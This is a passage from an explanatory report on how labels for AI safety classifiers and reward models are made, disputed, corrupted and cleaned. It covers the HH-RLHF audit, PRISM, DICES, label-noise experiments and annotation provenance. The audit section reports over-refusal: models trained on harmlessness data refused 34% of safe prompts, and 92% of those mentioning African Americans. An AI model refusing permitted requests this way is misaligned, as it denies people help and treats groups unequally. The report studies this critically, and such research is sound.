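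The classifier still learned some unintended associations. An early version confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants.", 17 were hateful, so the model could learn to react to the group's name alone. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples that paired insults with groups of people and with ordinary objects, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English.

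### When nobody defines harm

Anthropic took the opposite approach in its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data and deliberately didn't define harm, to get more varied conversations. For the harmlessness part, annotators tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two replies.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the result. Some annotators had asked about violent crimes, while one had asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The researchers read a random tenth of the 42,000 or so harmlessness comparisons and classified the reply that the original annotator had preferred:

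- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem;
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense;
- 43.7% were harmful, and won only because the other reply was worse.

The original annotators may still have chosen well, since they had to prefer one reply even when both were harmful. Developers make a mistake if they then treat the preferred reply as harmless, when it may only be less harmful than the alternative. The percentages also depend on the auditors' own standard, and only one auditor judged each conversation.

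The audit then measured what models learn from the data. The researchers trained three small, older models on either the helpfulness part alone or the full dataset. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness part. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

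Words for some minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmlessness part of the data, where people were trying to provoke the model. This resembles OpenAI's difficulty with "all immigrants". When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusal rate fell to 23% on safe prompts, but it also fell to 49% on unsafe ones. One of the other models refused slightly more safe prompts after the same filtering. Newer models may generalise better from the same labels, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

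### Models that read the policy

Traditionally, annotators use a policy to produce thousands of labels, and a classifier learns the policy from them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts this with giving the written policy directly to a language model, which judges each post against it. When the policy changes, the platform edits the text without waiting for new training labels.

Several models now work this way. In 2025, OpenAI released two called gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 and 120 billion parameters (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). *SingGuard* (2026) presents a model that returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the rule broken. *Case as Judge* keeps a library of decided cases, which a platform updates when its policy changes.

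*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests foundation models on the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. One of them, Shieldstral, receives the whole policy and ten questions, one for each kind of harm. The post gets the label with the highest score, or passes if every score is below 0.5. Llama Guard 4 learned a fixed list of harms in training, and the researchers had to override its built-in policy to make it use Bluesky's.

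Models of this kind can learn from contradictory labels. *CoPE* (2025) describes training a small model on policies that contradict each other, so that it has to read the policy instead of memorising one set of answers. The football forum's May and July labels would be suitable examples if each were paired with the rule in force at the time.

Human labels are still necessary to check whether a language model interprets the policy correctly. Tian and colleagues measure both human moderators and language models against posts labelled by specialists. On adult content, the models were about as good as a single non-expert and worse than the specialists. Correcting how a model interprets the policy can take seconds, whereas retraining moderators around the world is slow and expensive. But until someone notices a mistake, the model will repeat it on every similar post.

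### Illegal and disturbing material

Some material is illegal to collect for labelling. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and wanting to train a classifier is not generally a defence. So a developer can't send such images to an ordinary data vendor, or publish them for others to check the labels. Platforms mostly detect known images by comparing digital fingerprints, without showing the picture to another annotator. Developers can also collect illegal images by accident. Chehbouni and colleagues recall that LAION-5B, a huge public set of images and captions, went offline after researchers found child abuse material in it.

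The law also affects what a label means. OpenAI's classifier had a category for sexual acts that might be illegal in real life, and OpenAI based that category mostly on US law. If a developer in another country copies the labels, they might not match local law.

Legal material can still harm the people who read it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Careful teams tell annotators what to expect, let them skip items or leave, and limit their hours. Blurring images or showing them in greyscale may also reduce the shock, though it can hide details the annotator needs.

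The sampling approach that saves the most money on labels also exposes each annotator to far more abuse per hour. By OpenAI's figures, an annotator who labels 500 random posts would see about 17 harmful ones, while 500 posts chosen with OpenAI's mixture of sampling methods would include about 200. A project that uses this mixture should probably shorten shifts.

Artificial examples can replace some of this material. OpenAI used GPT-3 to write posts about self-harm when it had too few real ones. But adding large amounts of machine-written text without checking the labels made the classifier worse, so people still had to read some of it.

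### Do different groups judge differently?

They do, but group membership usually explains only a small part of the disagreement.

The most thorough data on safety comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 people in the United States, recruited across age and ethnic groups, judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The researchers excluded 19 people for poor-quality work, leaving 104 judgments per conversation. In the other part, people in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 judgments per conversation.

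In the 350-conversation part, the majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have spotted risks that others missed, or applied a stricter standard. Majority voting also adds to the gap, because a conversation that 40 of the 104 people consider unsafe still gets labelled safe.

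Researchers can easily miss differences between groups when they examine one characteristic at a time. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of gender alone on safety ratings and little effect of ethnicity alone, but the two mattered more in combination. Asian women reported fewer safety risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than men of the same ethnicity.

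*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found larger differences in sexism labels. It estimates that the odds of a Black annotator labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator. If a White annotator had a 50% chance of labelling a particular tweet sexist, a comparable Black annotator would have an 85% chance, and a comparable Latino annotator about 32%. Yet differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Both results can hold because most tweets may be clear to everyone, with the groups differing mainly on borderline ones.

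*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets that also found only a limited role for age, gender, location, income, politics and education. Two people of the same age, sex and ethnicity can still disagree on nearly every relevant question. A demographically balanced panel is worth recruiting, but it may not include the relevant range of opinion.

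### PRISM: no favourite for the majority

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents opinion-based scores collected in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. They included samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer, without guidelines on what made an answer good, and the conversation continued with the favourite.

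*PRISM-X* (2026) still uses the data because few other collections connect people's preferences to such detailed profiles.

The ranking of the 21 models changed depending on who judged them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of this is chance, since the ranking also varied a lot between random groups of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model might rank lower in a region because people there asked about something it handled badly.

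In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% if people had no preference. If everyone were given that model, most people would therefore have preferred one of the alternatives.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that choose one model for the whole country. Panels of 100 White participants tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole rated slightly better than those picked by representative panels, but non-White participants did worse under the White panels. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have chosen the White panel without noticing that non-White participants did worse.

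### When every answer is alike

Annotators can also appear to agree because nobody showed them an answer they would disagree about. Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot, and both candidate replies offer secular comfort. A religious annotator and an atheist may pick the same reply, but the data won't show that the religious annotator would have preferred one that mentioned faith.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers deliberately reflected different values; one might be traditional, another secular and the third balanced. People varied widely within every country, although most were near the middle. When 21 models answered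 the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and matched the positions of only 41% of people.

Asking a model for four separate answers therefore gives annotators little to disagree about. On average, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer. When the researchers asked for all four answers at once and told the model to represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets learned to express chosen values much better. But GPT-4o both labelled the preferred answers and judged the trained models, so this part of the study didn't test whether people would notice the improvement.

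Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions split on a single prompt.

Most everyday disagreements between annotators are about smaller matters than values. Some are about length, as described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues found that about a fifth of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 involved an ambiguous request. More rigorous annotator training would not remove these differences, unless the guidelines told everyone to prefer short answers.

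### What to do with a split vote

Of the 200 forum members, 92 found the post hateful. Suppose 40 members belong to the religious minority, and 36 of them found it hateful, compared with 56 of the other 160. The forum could use these answers in several ways.

| Method | Result for the post | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not hateful | Hides the minority's view |
| Publish the distribution | 46% say hateful | Somebody still has to decide what to do |
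| Model each annotator | A prediction of how each person would judge a new post | Needs many labels from each person |
| Choose a jury with half its seats for the minority | About 63% say hateful, so hateful | The result depends on who allocates the seats |

Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed the last of these methods in *Jury Learning* (2022). The developer specifies how many jurors should come from each group. The system predicts how each annotator in the dataset would judge a new post. It then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predictions in each, and reports the median of those averages.

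The method's main advantage is that somebody has to state whose opinion counts. A majority vote also gives each group a weight, but that weight depends on who happened to sign up for the work. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) observes that Gordon and colleagues compared their model with one that used only the text, but not with one given each annotator's identity and no demographic details. It is therefore unclear how much the demographic information contributed to the model's predictions.

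*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the spread of labels on an item or each annotator's own label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, used it to predict that annotator's new ones, and combined the predictions to estimate the spread. These estimates were competitive, so a project that models individual annotators may not need a separate system to predict the spread.

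Reward models can keep some of the disagreement too. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model often favoured one answer as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. They trained another kind that predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, both kinds correctly predicted about 66% of annotators' choices. They also measured how often each kind ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than one that wasn't. The ordinary model did so 46% of the time and the new one 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

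That is an improvement without reducing accuracy, but 62% is too low for a developer to rely on the model to find disputed cases. A developer would also have to decide how the chatbot should handle those cases, such as by asking the user what they want.

### One standard or many?

A forum has to decide whether to leave a post online even when annotators disagree about it, and users can reasonably expect it to decide similar cases in the same way. Users can read a written rule before posting and cite it in an appeal. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule exposes the chosen standard to criticism, whereas the standard behind a set of majority votes is hard to identify. Some dissent also deserves no weight. For example, a classifier doesn't need to be more tolerant of death threats because a tenth of annotators see nothing wrong with one.

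Moderation rules still reflect the values of the people who write them. Those people decide, for example, whether football fans count as a protected group, and they may never have met anyone from the minority whose club is under attack. Rules also leave gaps, which moderators fill with their own opinions. For some questions, such as how much sympathy a chatbot should show, there may be no good reason to apply one answer to everyone.

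Collecting a representative range of opinions is expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected opinions from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Storing each annotator's label separately costs almost nothing by comparison, and it lets developers compute a majority later without losing the individual labels. The best arrangement is probably to apply one published rule where the platform must act, collect opinions separately when writing or revising that rule, and always keep the two kinds of label in separate files.

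A developer that chooses a fixed standard also has to test its model against that standard. General chatbot tests often use another model as the judge, and the judge's standard may differ from the developer's. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in one such test, WildBench. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge favored compliance every time. A model instructed to refuse whenever annotators were seriously divided would have lost points for following that rule.

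## What wrong labels do to a trained model

Some wrong labels reach training no matter what checks a project runs. The harm depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as how many. Careless clicking weakens what a reward model learns, but if annotators all make the same mistake, the model learns it as if it were correct.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B, and carelessness reverses a fraction e of all labels, whatever the answers say. A label for A then comes either from someone who preferred A and recorded it correctly or from someone who preferred B and didn't:

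observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, an answer that people prefer 90% of the time appears to be preferred 74% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's estimated score gap between the two answers falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The preferred answer still scores higher at any flip rate below one half. At exactly one half, every pair appears evenly split.

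Because flipped labels weaken the signal, a project needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to find out which answer is preferred in a close pair, where e is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Flips also shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its gap, but a 99% preference keeps only 29%. The reward model therefore loses much of the difference between a slightly worse answer and a terrible one.

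### Errors on hard pairs

Annotators make more mistakes when the choice is difficult. Suppose they flip 5% of labels on obvious pairs, where 90% of true preferences favor one response, and 40% on difficult pairs, where 60% do. The recorded labels would then favor that response 86% of the time on obvious pairs and 52% on difficult ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average flip rate is 22.5%, but the reward model learns the obvious distinctions well and the difficult ones hardly at all. A test made up of obvious pairs would not reveal the model's weakness on difficult ones.

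*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. The researchers trained a reward model on the data, sorted 512 comparisons by the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, and had GPT-4 judge each comparison 12 times. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the comparisons and matched the recorded label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% and matched the label less than half the time. Some of those labels may be mistakes, and others may reflect an even split in people's tastes.

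### Errors in one direction

Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer a cautious, correct answer to a confident one with a mistake in it. If the confident tone sways 30% of the annotators who would otherwise have chosen the cautious answer, the cautious answer's share drops to 42%. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the random example, but the reward model learns to score the mistaken answer higher, and collecting more labels would reinforce the error.

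| Errors | Wrong labels on the pair | True share for A | Observed share for A | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Concentrated on hard pairs like this one | 40% | 60% | 52% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| All against A | 18% | 60% | 42% | 0.41 | −0.32 |

### How many labels are wrong?

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier confidently contradicts. The classifier predicts each label without having trained on that record.

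| Dataset | Who made the labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP, built from votes on Reddit comments | People | 47.8% |

The figure for HH-RLHF is probably much too high. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 items, twice the roughly 160,000 comparisons in the dataset, so they apparently labelled each chosen answer "good" and each rejected answer "bad". When both answers are good, the rejected one is still labelled "bad", and a classifier that sees it alone will contradict that label even if the annotator chose well. The figure for SHP is close to what a classifier would get by guessing between two equally common labels.

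HelpSteer's annotators rated answers one at a time, so the method suits that dataset better. But a low figure doesn't prove that the labels are right either, because a classifier that can seldom predict labels confidently will rarely flag any as wrong. In the same paper, the best reward model explained only 38% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, even when the researchers had flipped just 5% of the training labels.

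Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared HH-RLHF's labels with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight disagreed with the label on 7.1% of comparisons, five to seven disagreed with it on another 18.7%, and all eight agreed with it on only 37.1%. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

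Three people then judged 160 of the comparisons again, and could call both answers good or both bad. From their judgments and notes, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability. The table shows how common each source was among comparisons where all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label.

| Source | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | The user asks for date ideas other than board games, and the chosen answer suggests board games | 64% |
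| Subjective request | One answer suggests shopping, the other a zoo | 6% |
| Different criteria | One answer is direct, the other asks a follow-up question | 6% |
| Different thresholds | Both give poor tips for keeping cool, but some people like the wording of one | 6% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | Both help the user cheat in an exam | 9% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | Both wander off the subject | 9% |

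Only the top row consists of clear mistakes. If its share held for every label that all eight reward models contradicted, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. The remaining labels surely include others, but 4.5% is far below 39%. The shares also come from at most 40 comparisons.

Careful people have different tastes. On pairs where readers split 70 to 30, even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would disagree with 30% of honest labels. Real reward models also have faults, such as scoring long answers too highly, and they aren't given the guidelines the annotators followed. Eight models trained on similar data may share those faults, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judgments.

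Even when a task has a programmed reward, a label that contradicts it isn't necessarily wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen contradict the programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise, but random carelessness can't push the rate above 50%. The annotators were presumably judging something the reward didn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

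### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can add mistakes to the labels instead of having to identify real ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of its labels with random ones. The labels have seven levels, three on each side of a tie, so a random replacement reverses a preference only three times in seven.

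| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed, approximately | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

Accuracy falls slowly until the labels contain almost no information, which is consistent with the flip-rate formula. The decline varied by subject. With three quarters of the labels replaced, accuracy fell from 90% to 74% on safety questions and from 73% to 55%, close to guessing, on the hardest chat questions.

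Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one level up or down, which they call a systematic shift. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 85% even when they moved every label. However, they chose the direction of each move at random, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of annotators who all lean the same way.

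Models can also appear robust to wrong labels because those labels had little effect on accuracy even when correct. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes training with extra labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping up to half of these extra labels barely changed the models' accuracy at picking the better answer, although their estimates of preference strength got worse. With half of them flipped, the extra labels contain no information, so they had probably contributed little to accuracy before any were flipped.

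Chatbots trained directly on flipped comparisons can suffer more than the reward-model results suggest. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of UltraFeedback's comparisons, then trained a small model with each of six methods designed for unreliable labels. They compared each version's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on the original labels. At a flip rate of 30%, four of the six methods won only 27% to 39% of the time, while ROPO won 57% and the researchers' own method won 62%. These results come from single runs on 80 prompts, with a reward model as the judge, so the five-point difference between the best two could easily be chance.

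### The wrong answers that were right

Some researchers have reported that models can learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. The label here is the reference solution, which a program compares with the model's answer. One group reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect solutions came within 5% of one trained on correct solutions. Another reported a loss of only 3% with random rewards.

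Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect solutions in the first group's data and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer written in another format. They then checked the data more fully with GPT-5 Pro, another model and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it.

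After this cleaning, training on incorrect solutions lowered accuracy across mathematics tests by 8.5% to 10% compared with training on correct ones. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When a tenth of the solutions were wrong, the loss was 1.5%. Training on random numbers in place of solutions left the model worse than it had been before training.

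Zhu and Kang then tested real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled records. Models trained on the original records were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A wrong reference solution differs from a mistaken preference, so these percentages don't apply to preference comparisons. The problem of correct answers mislabelled as wrong is still relevant to any noise experiment, because researchers who overestimate the noise will overestimate how well the model tolerates it.

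### Removing and reversing labels

Asking more people about every pair would be the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 28 to 97 judgments, depending on the confidence required, to estimate how people split on one fairly close pair to within ten percentage points. Developers therefore often use models to find suspicious labels, then remove or reverse them.

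*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful method removed a comparison when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove opposed labels | Reverse opposed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
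| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five cleaning methods reversed labels, and this gave worse results than no cleaning in 17 of 20 tests. One explanation is that many of the opposed pairs had no clear winner. Removing such a pair does little harm, whereas reversing its label replaces one arbitrary preference with another.

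A reward model also produced the scores in the table, so any bias that reward models share would make cleaning by reward models look more effective. Comparisons judged by GPT-4o give some independent support. In these, chatbots trained after majority-vote removal won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, although counting ties as successes makes the method look better.

The 2024 study of HH-RLHF had used a more selective method. Yeh, Tao and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models voted against, removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels got only one to three supporting votes, and kept the rest. On 100 prompts, the resulting chatbot won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. But in the later benchmark, reversing labels after a unanimous vote helped on HH-RLHF and lowered the score on the other three datasets, so the method may not transfer well.

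They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and the cleaned version contained fewer difficult comparisons, so some of that rise was inevitable, as with the agreement figures for filtered data.

Cho and colleagues' method uses the chatbot itself to adjust labels during training. After a period of ordinary training, it measures how far the chatbot has moved towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A large movement towards the chosen answer supports the label, a large movement towards the rejected answer suggests the label is reversed, and a small movement suggests a tie. The training algorithm then combines updates for the three possibilities. Starting these adjustments immediately and without a check on confidence made the chatbot worse than ordinary training did.

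With a fifth of the labels flipped, the method gave a flipped comparison a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for training but too inaccurate for auditing. At an injected flip rate of only 5%, the method still assigned 27% of the total weight to the "flip" possibility. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when the chatbot and its starting version share a systematic error.

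### Correcting the loss

Developers who know the flip rate can keep every label and change the loss instead:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(opposite)) / (1 − 2e)

Here L(label) is the ordinary loss for the recorded choice, and L(opposite) is the ordinary loss for the other choice. Suppose the correct choice is A and the reward model scores A one point above B. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. With a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is A and 1.65 when it is B. Since 80% of labels will be A and 20% will be B, the average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

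The correction works on average, but it makes individual records more influential. When e is 0.4, it multiplies the ordinary loss by three and subtracts twice the opposite loss. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so if a comparison appears only once, the training algorithm can keep reducing the loss by widening the score gap. Developers therefore need another way to stop the model from fitting individual labels too closely.

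A wrong estimate of e can produce an impossible result. Suppose the true preference is 90% and the true flip rate e is 0.1, so 82% of labels favour A. A developer who assumes a rate of 0.2 will calculate a true preference of (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. The method also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, and it can make the estimate worse when they aren't. In the example of the confident mistake, the cautious answer's share had fallen from 60% to 42%, and the same correction lowers it further, to 37%.

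Pan and colleagues tested forward correction, a closely related method that adjusts the model's predictions for the estimated flip rate. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, which should have suited the method, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it reduced the average squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. Their own method, which leaves out records whose labels don't fit those on similar answers, reduced it to 0.057. They concede that their method fails if the errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, where half the reference solutions were wrong in ways that depended on the problem, algorithms designed to cope with noise did about as well as the standard one.

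In Cho and colleagues' results, a method labelled "rDPO" fell from 49% to 27% as they added flips. This may not be evidence about the corrected loss, because although "rDPO" often refers to that loss, they cite a different paper for it.

### Weighting by reliability

When a dataset records who made each label, developers can give more weight to reliable annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this with reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO) in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. RGPO applies the Dawid-Skene method with ties allowed, then drops the comparisons it estimates to be ties and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the comparison gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

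On MultiPref, adding RGPO to direct preference optimisation raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The same change lowered a Qwen model's rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were larger with SimPO, another training method, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. There, RGPO raised the Llama model's win rate on another benchmark from 12% to 26%, still below the 32% it had before any preference training.

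Some of the benefit may come from discarding close pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. Simply removing the comparisons on which annotators reported the least confidence raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard rate to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because Nvidia didn't publish annotator identities. Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings that came first in a record as one annotator's, all those that came second as another's, and so on. This gave them six "annotators" instead of about 1,000. The method can't have learned which individuals were reliable, so any improvement must have another cause.

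### When annotators share a bias

None of these remedies can detect a shared bias from the labels alone. If most annotators prefer wrong answers that sound confident, the labels look the same as they would if confidence made an answer better.

| Remedy | Assumption | Likely result if most annotators prefer confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse labels using a model trained on the same data | Most labels on similar answers are right | Removes or reverses some of the correct labels |
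| Remove labels using outside reward models | Their errors differ from the annotators' | Helps only if the outside models don't have the same bias |
| Correct the loss with a single flip rate | Errors are equally likely in both directions | Strengthens the wrong preference |
| Weight annotators by estimated reliability | Accurate annotators agree with one another more | Gives less weight to people who checked the facts |

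Correcting a bias that annotators share requires evidence from outside their labels. A project could have a fact-checker note the errors in a sample of answer pairs, then ask annotators to judge the pairs again with the notes. A second group should judge its pairs again without the notes, because people change many of their choices even when given no new information. If annotators go from choosing the cautious answer 42% of the time to 60%, and only those who saw the notes show this rise, the project has measured the bias and its direction. It can then relabel similar pairs, or correct the training loss with a separate error rate for each direction.

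## Establishing who or what produced a label

Several remedies for wrong labels depend on knowing who made the labels. For example, weighting annotators by reliability works only if each account belongs to one person and that person does the judging. A label's provenance is the record of who or what made it, when, under which guidelines, and what happened to it afterwards.

A label's provenance is separate from its quality. Suppose a developer pays a chemist to choose the better of two answers about solvents, and the chemist pastes both into a chatbot and copies its choice. The label may well be correct, but its recorded origin is false. A label can also be wrong even if the record correctly names who made it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training.

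A developer that only wants correct labels may not mind if annotators copy a chatbot's verdicts. Copying does damage when the developer counts those verdicts as separate opinions. Suppose three annotators vote on each comparison, and each independently has a 30% chance of copying the same chatbot. At least two of them will copy it on about 22% of comparisons, so the chatbot alone will decide the majority in those cases. Agreement between annotators will also rise, which will make the data look better.

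### What a record needs to contain

The salty-sea comparison had an annotator code, a guidelines version and a time. Tracing a fault requires more than that.

| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Project and batch | Everyday questions, batch 31 | Finds labels made under the same conditions |
| Origin of the prompt and answers | Prompt from an annotator, answers from chatbot versions 3.8 and 4.0 | Shows which models' writing is in the data |
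| Maker of the label | A person, without AI help | Separates human judgments from AI feedback and from model suggestions that a person approved |
| Account and last identity check | a-20417, checked 2 May | Connects the label to a person, whose name the vendor stores elsewhere |
| Guidelines version and language | 3.2, Spanish | Separates a changed rule from a mistake |
| Order on screen | Answer B first | Reveals a habit of picking the first answer |
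| Later changes | Reviewer r-112 changed B to A, original kept | Allows someone to undo a bad correction |
| Uses | Dataset 7, reward model 12 | Finds the models that a faulty label affected |

Fields missing from a dataset are hard to reconstruct later. Nvidia published HelpSteer2 without annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated its roughly 1,000 annotators as if they were six people.

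In an invented example of how the fields work together, a developer finds in August that reward model 12 gives high scores to short, incomplete answers in Spanish. The model learned from six batches of Spanish comparisons. Fact-checkers sample each batch and find that annotators wrongly chose the incomplete answer in 31% of comparisons in batch 31, compared with about 8% in the other five batches.

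Forty people worked on batch 31, all using a new Spanish translation of guidelines 3.2. The English version told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if both were complete, but the translator had left out the condition. Thirty-seven of the annotators had rarely made the error of choosing a shorter but incomplete answer before, and in this batch they had followed the instructions they were given. The other three had made the same error under version 3.1, so the vendor needed to review their work separately. A search for other work done with the faulty translation found another 1,100 comparisons in a different project.

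The developer also has to find which models the batch affected. Reward model 12 helped train chatbot 4.1. Engineers later used its scores to choose demonstrations for chatbot 4.2, which never trained on batch 31 but may have learned the same fault. Deleting the batch doesn't change any of these models, so the developer has to correct the labels, retrain the reward model, and test both chatbots before deciding whether to retrain them too.

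### How much "human" work comes from a machine?

The trace above assumes that the people in the records did the work. Researchers began to doubt this soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from people's and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of their summaries, though the sample was only 46 summaries.

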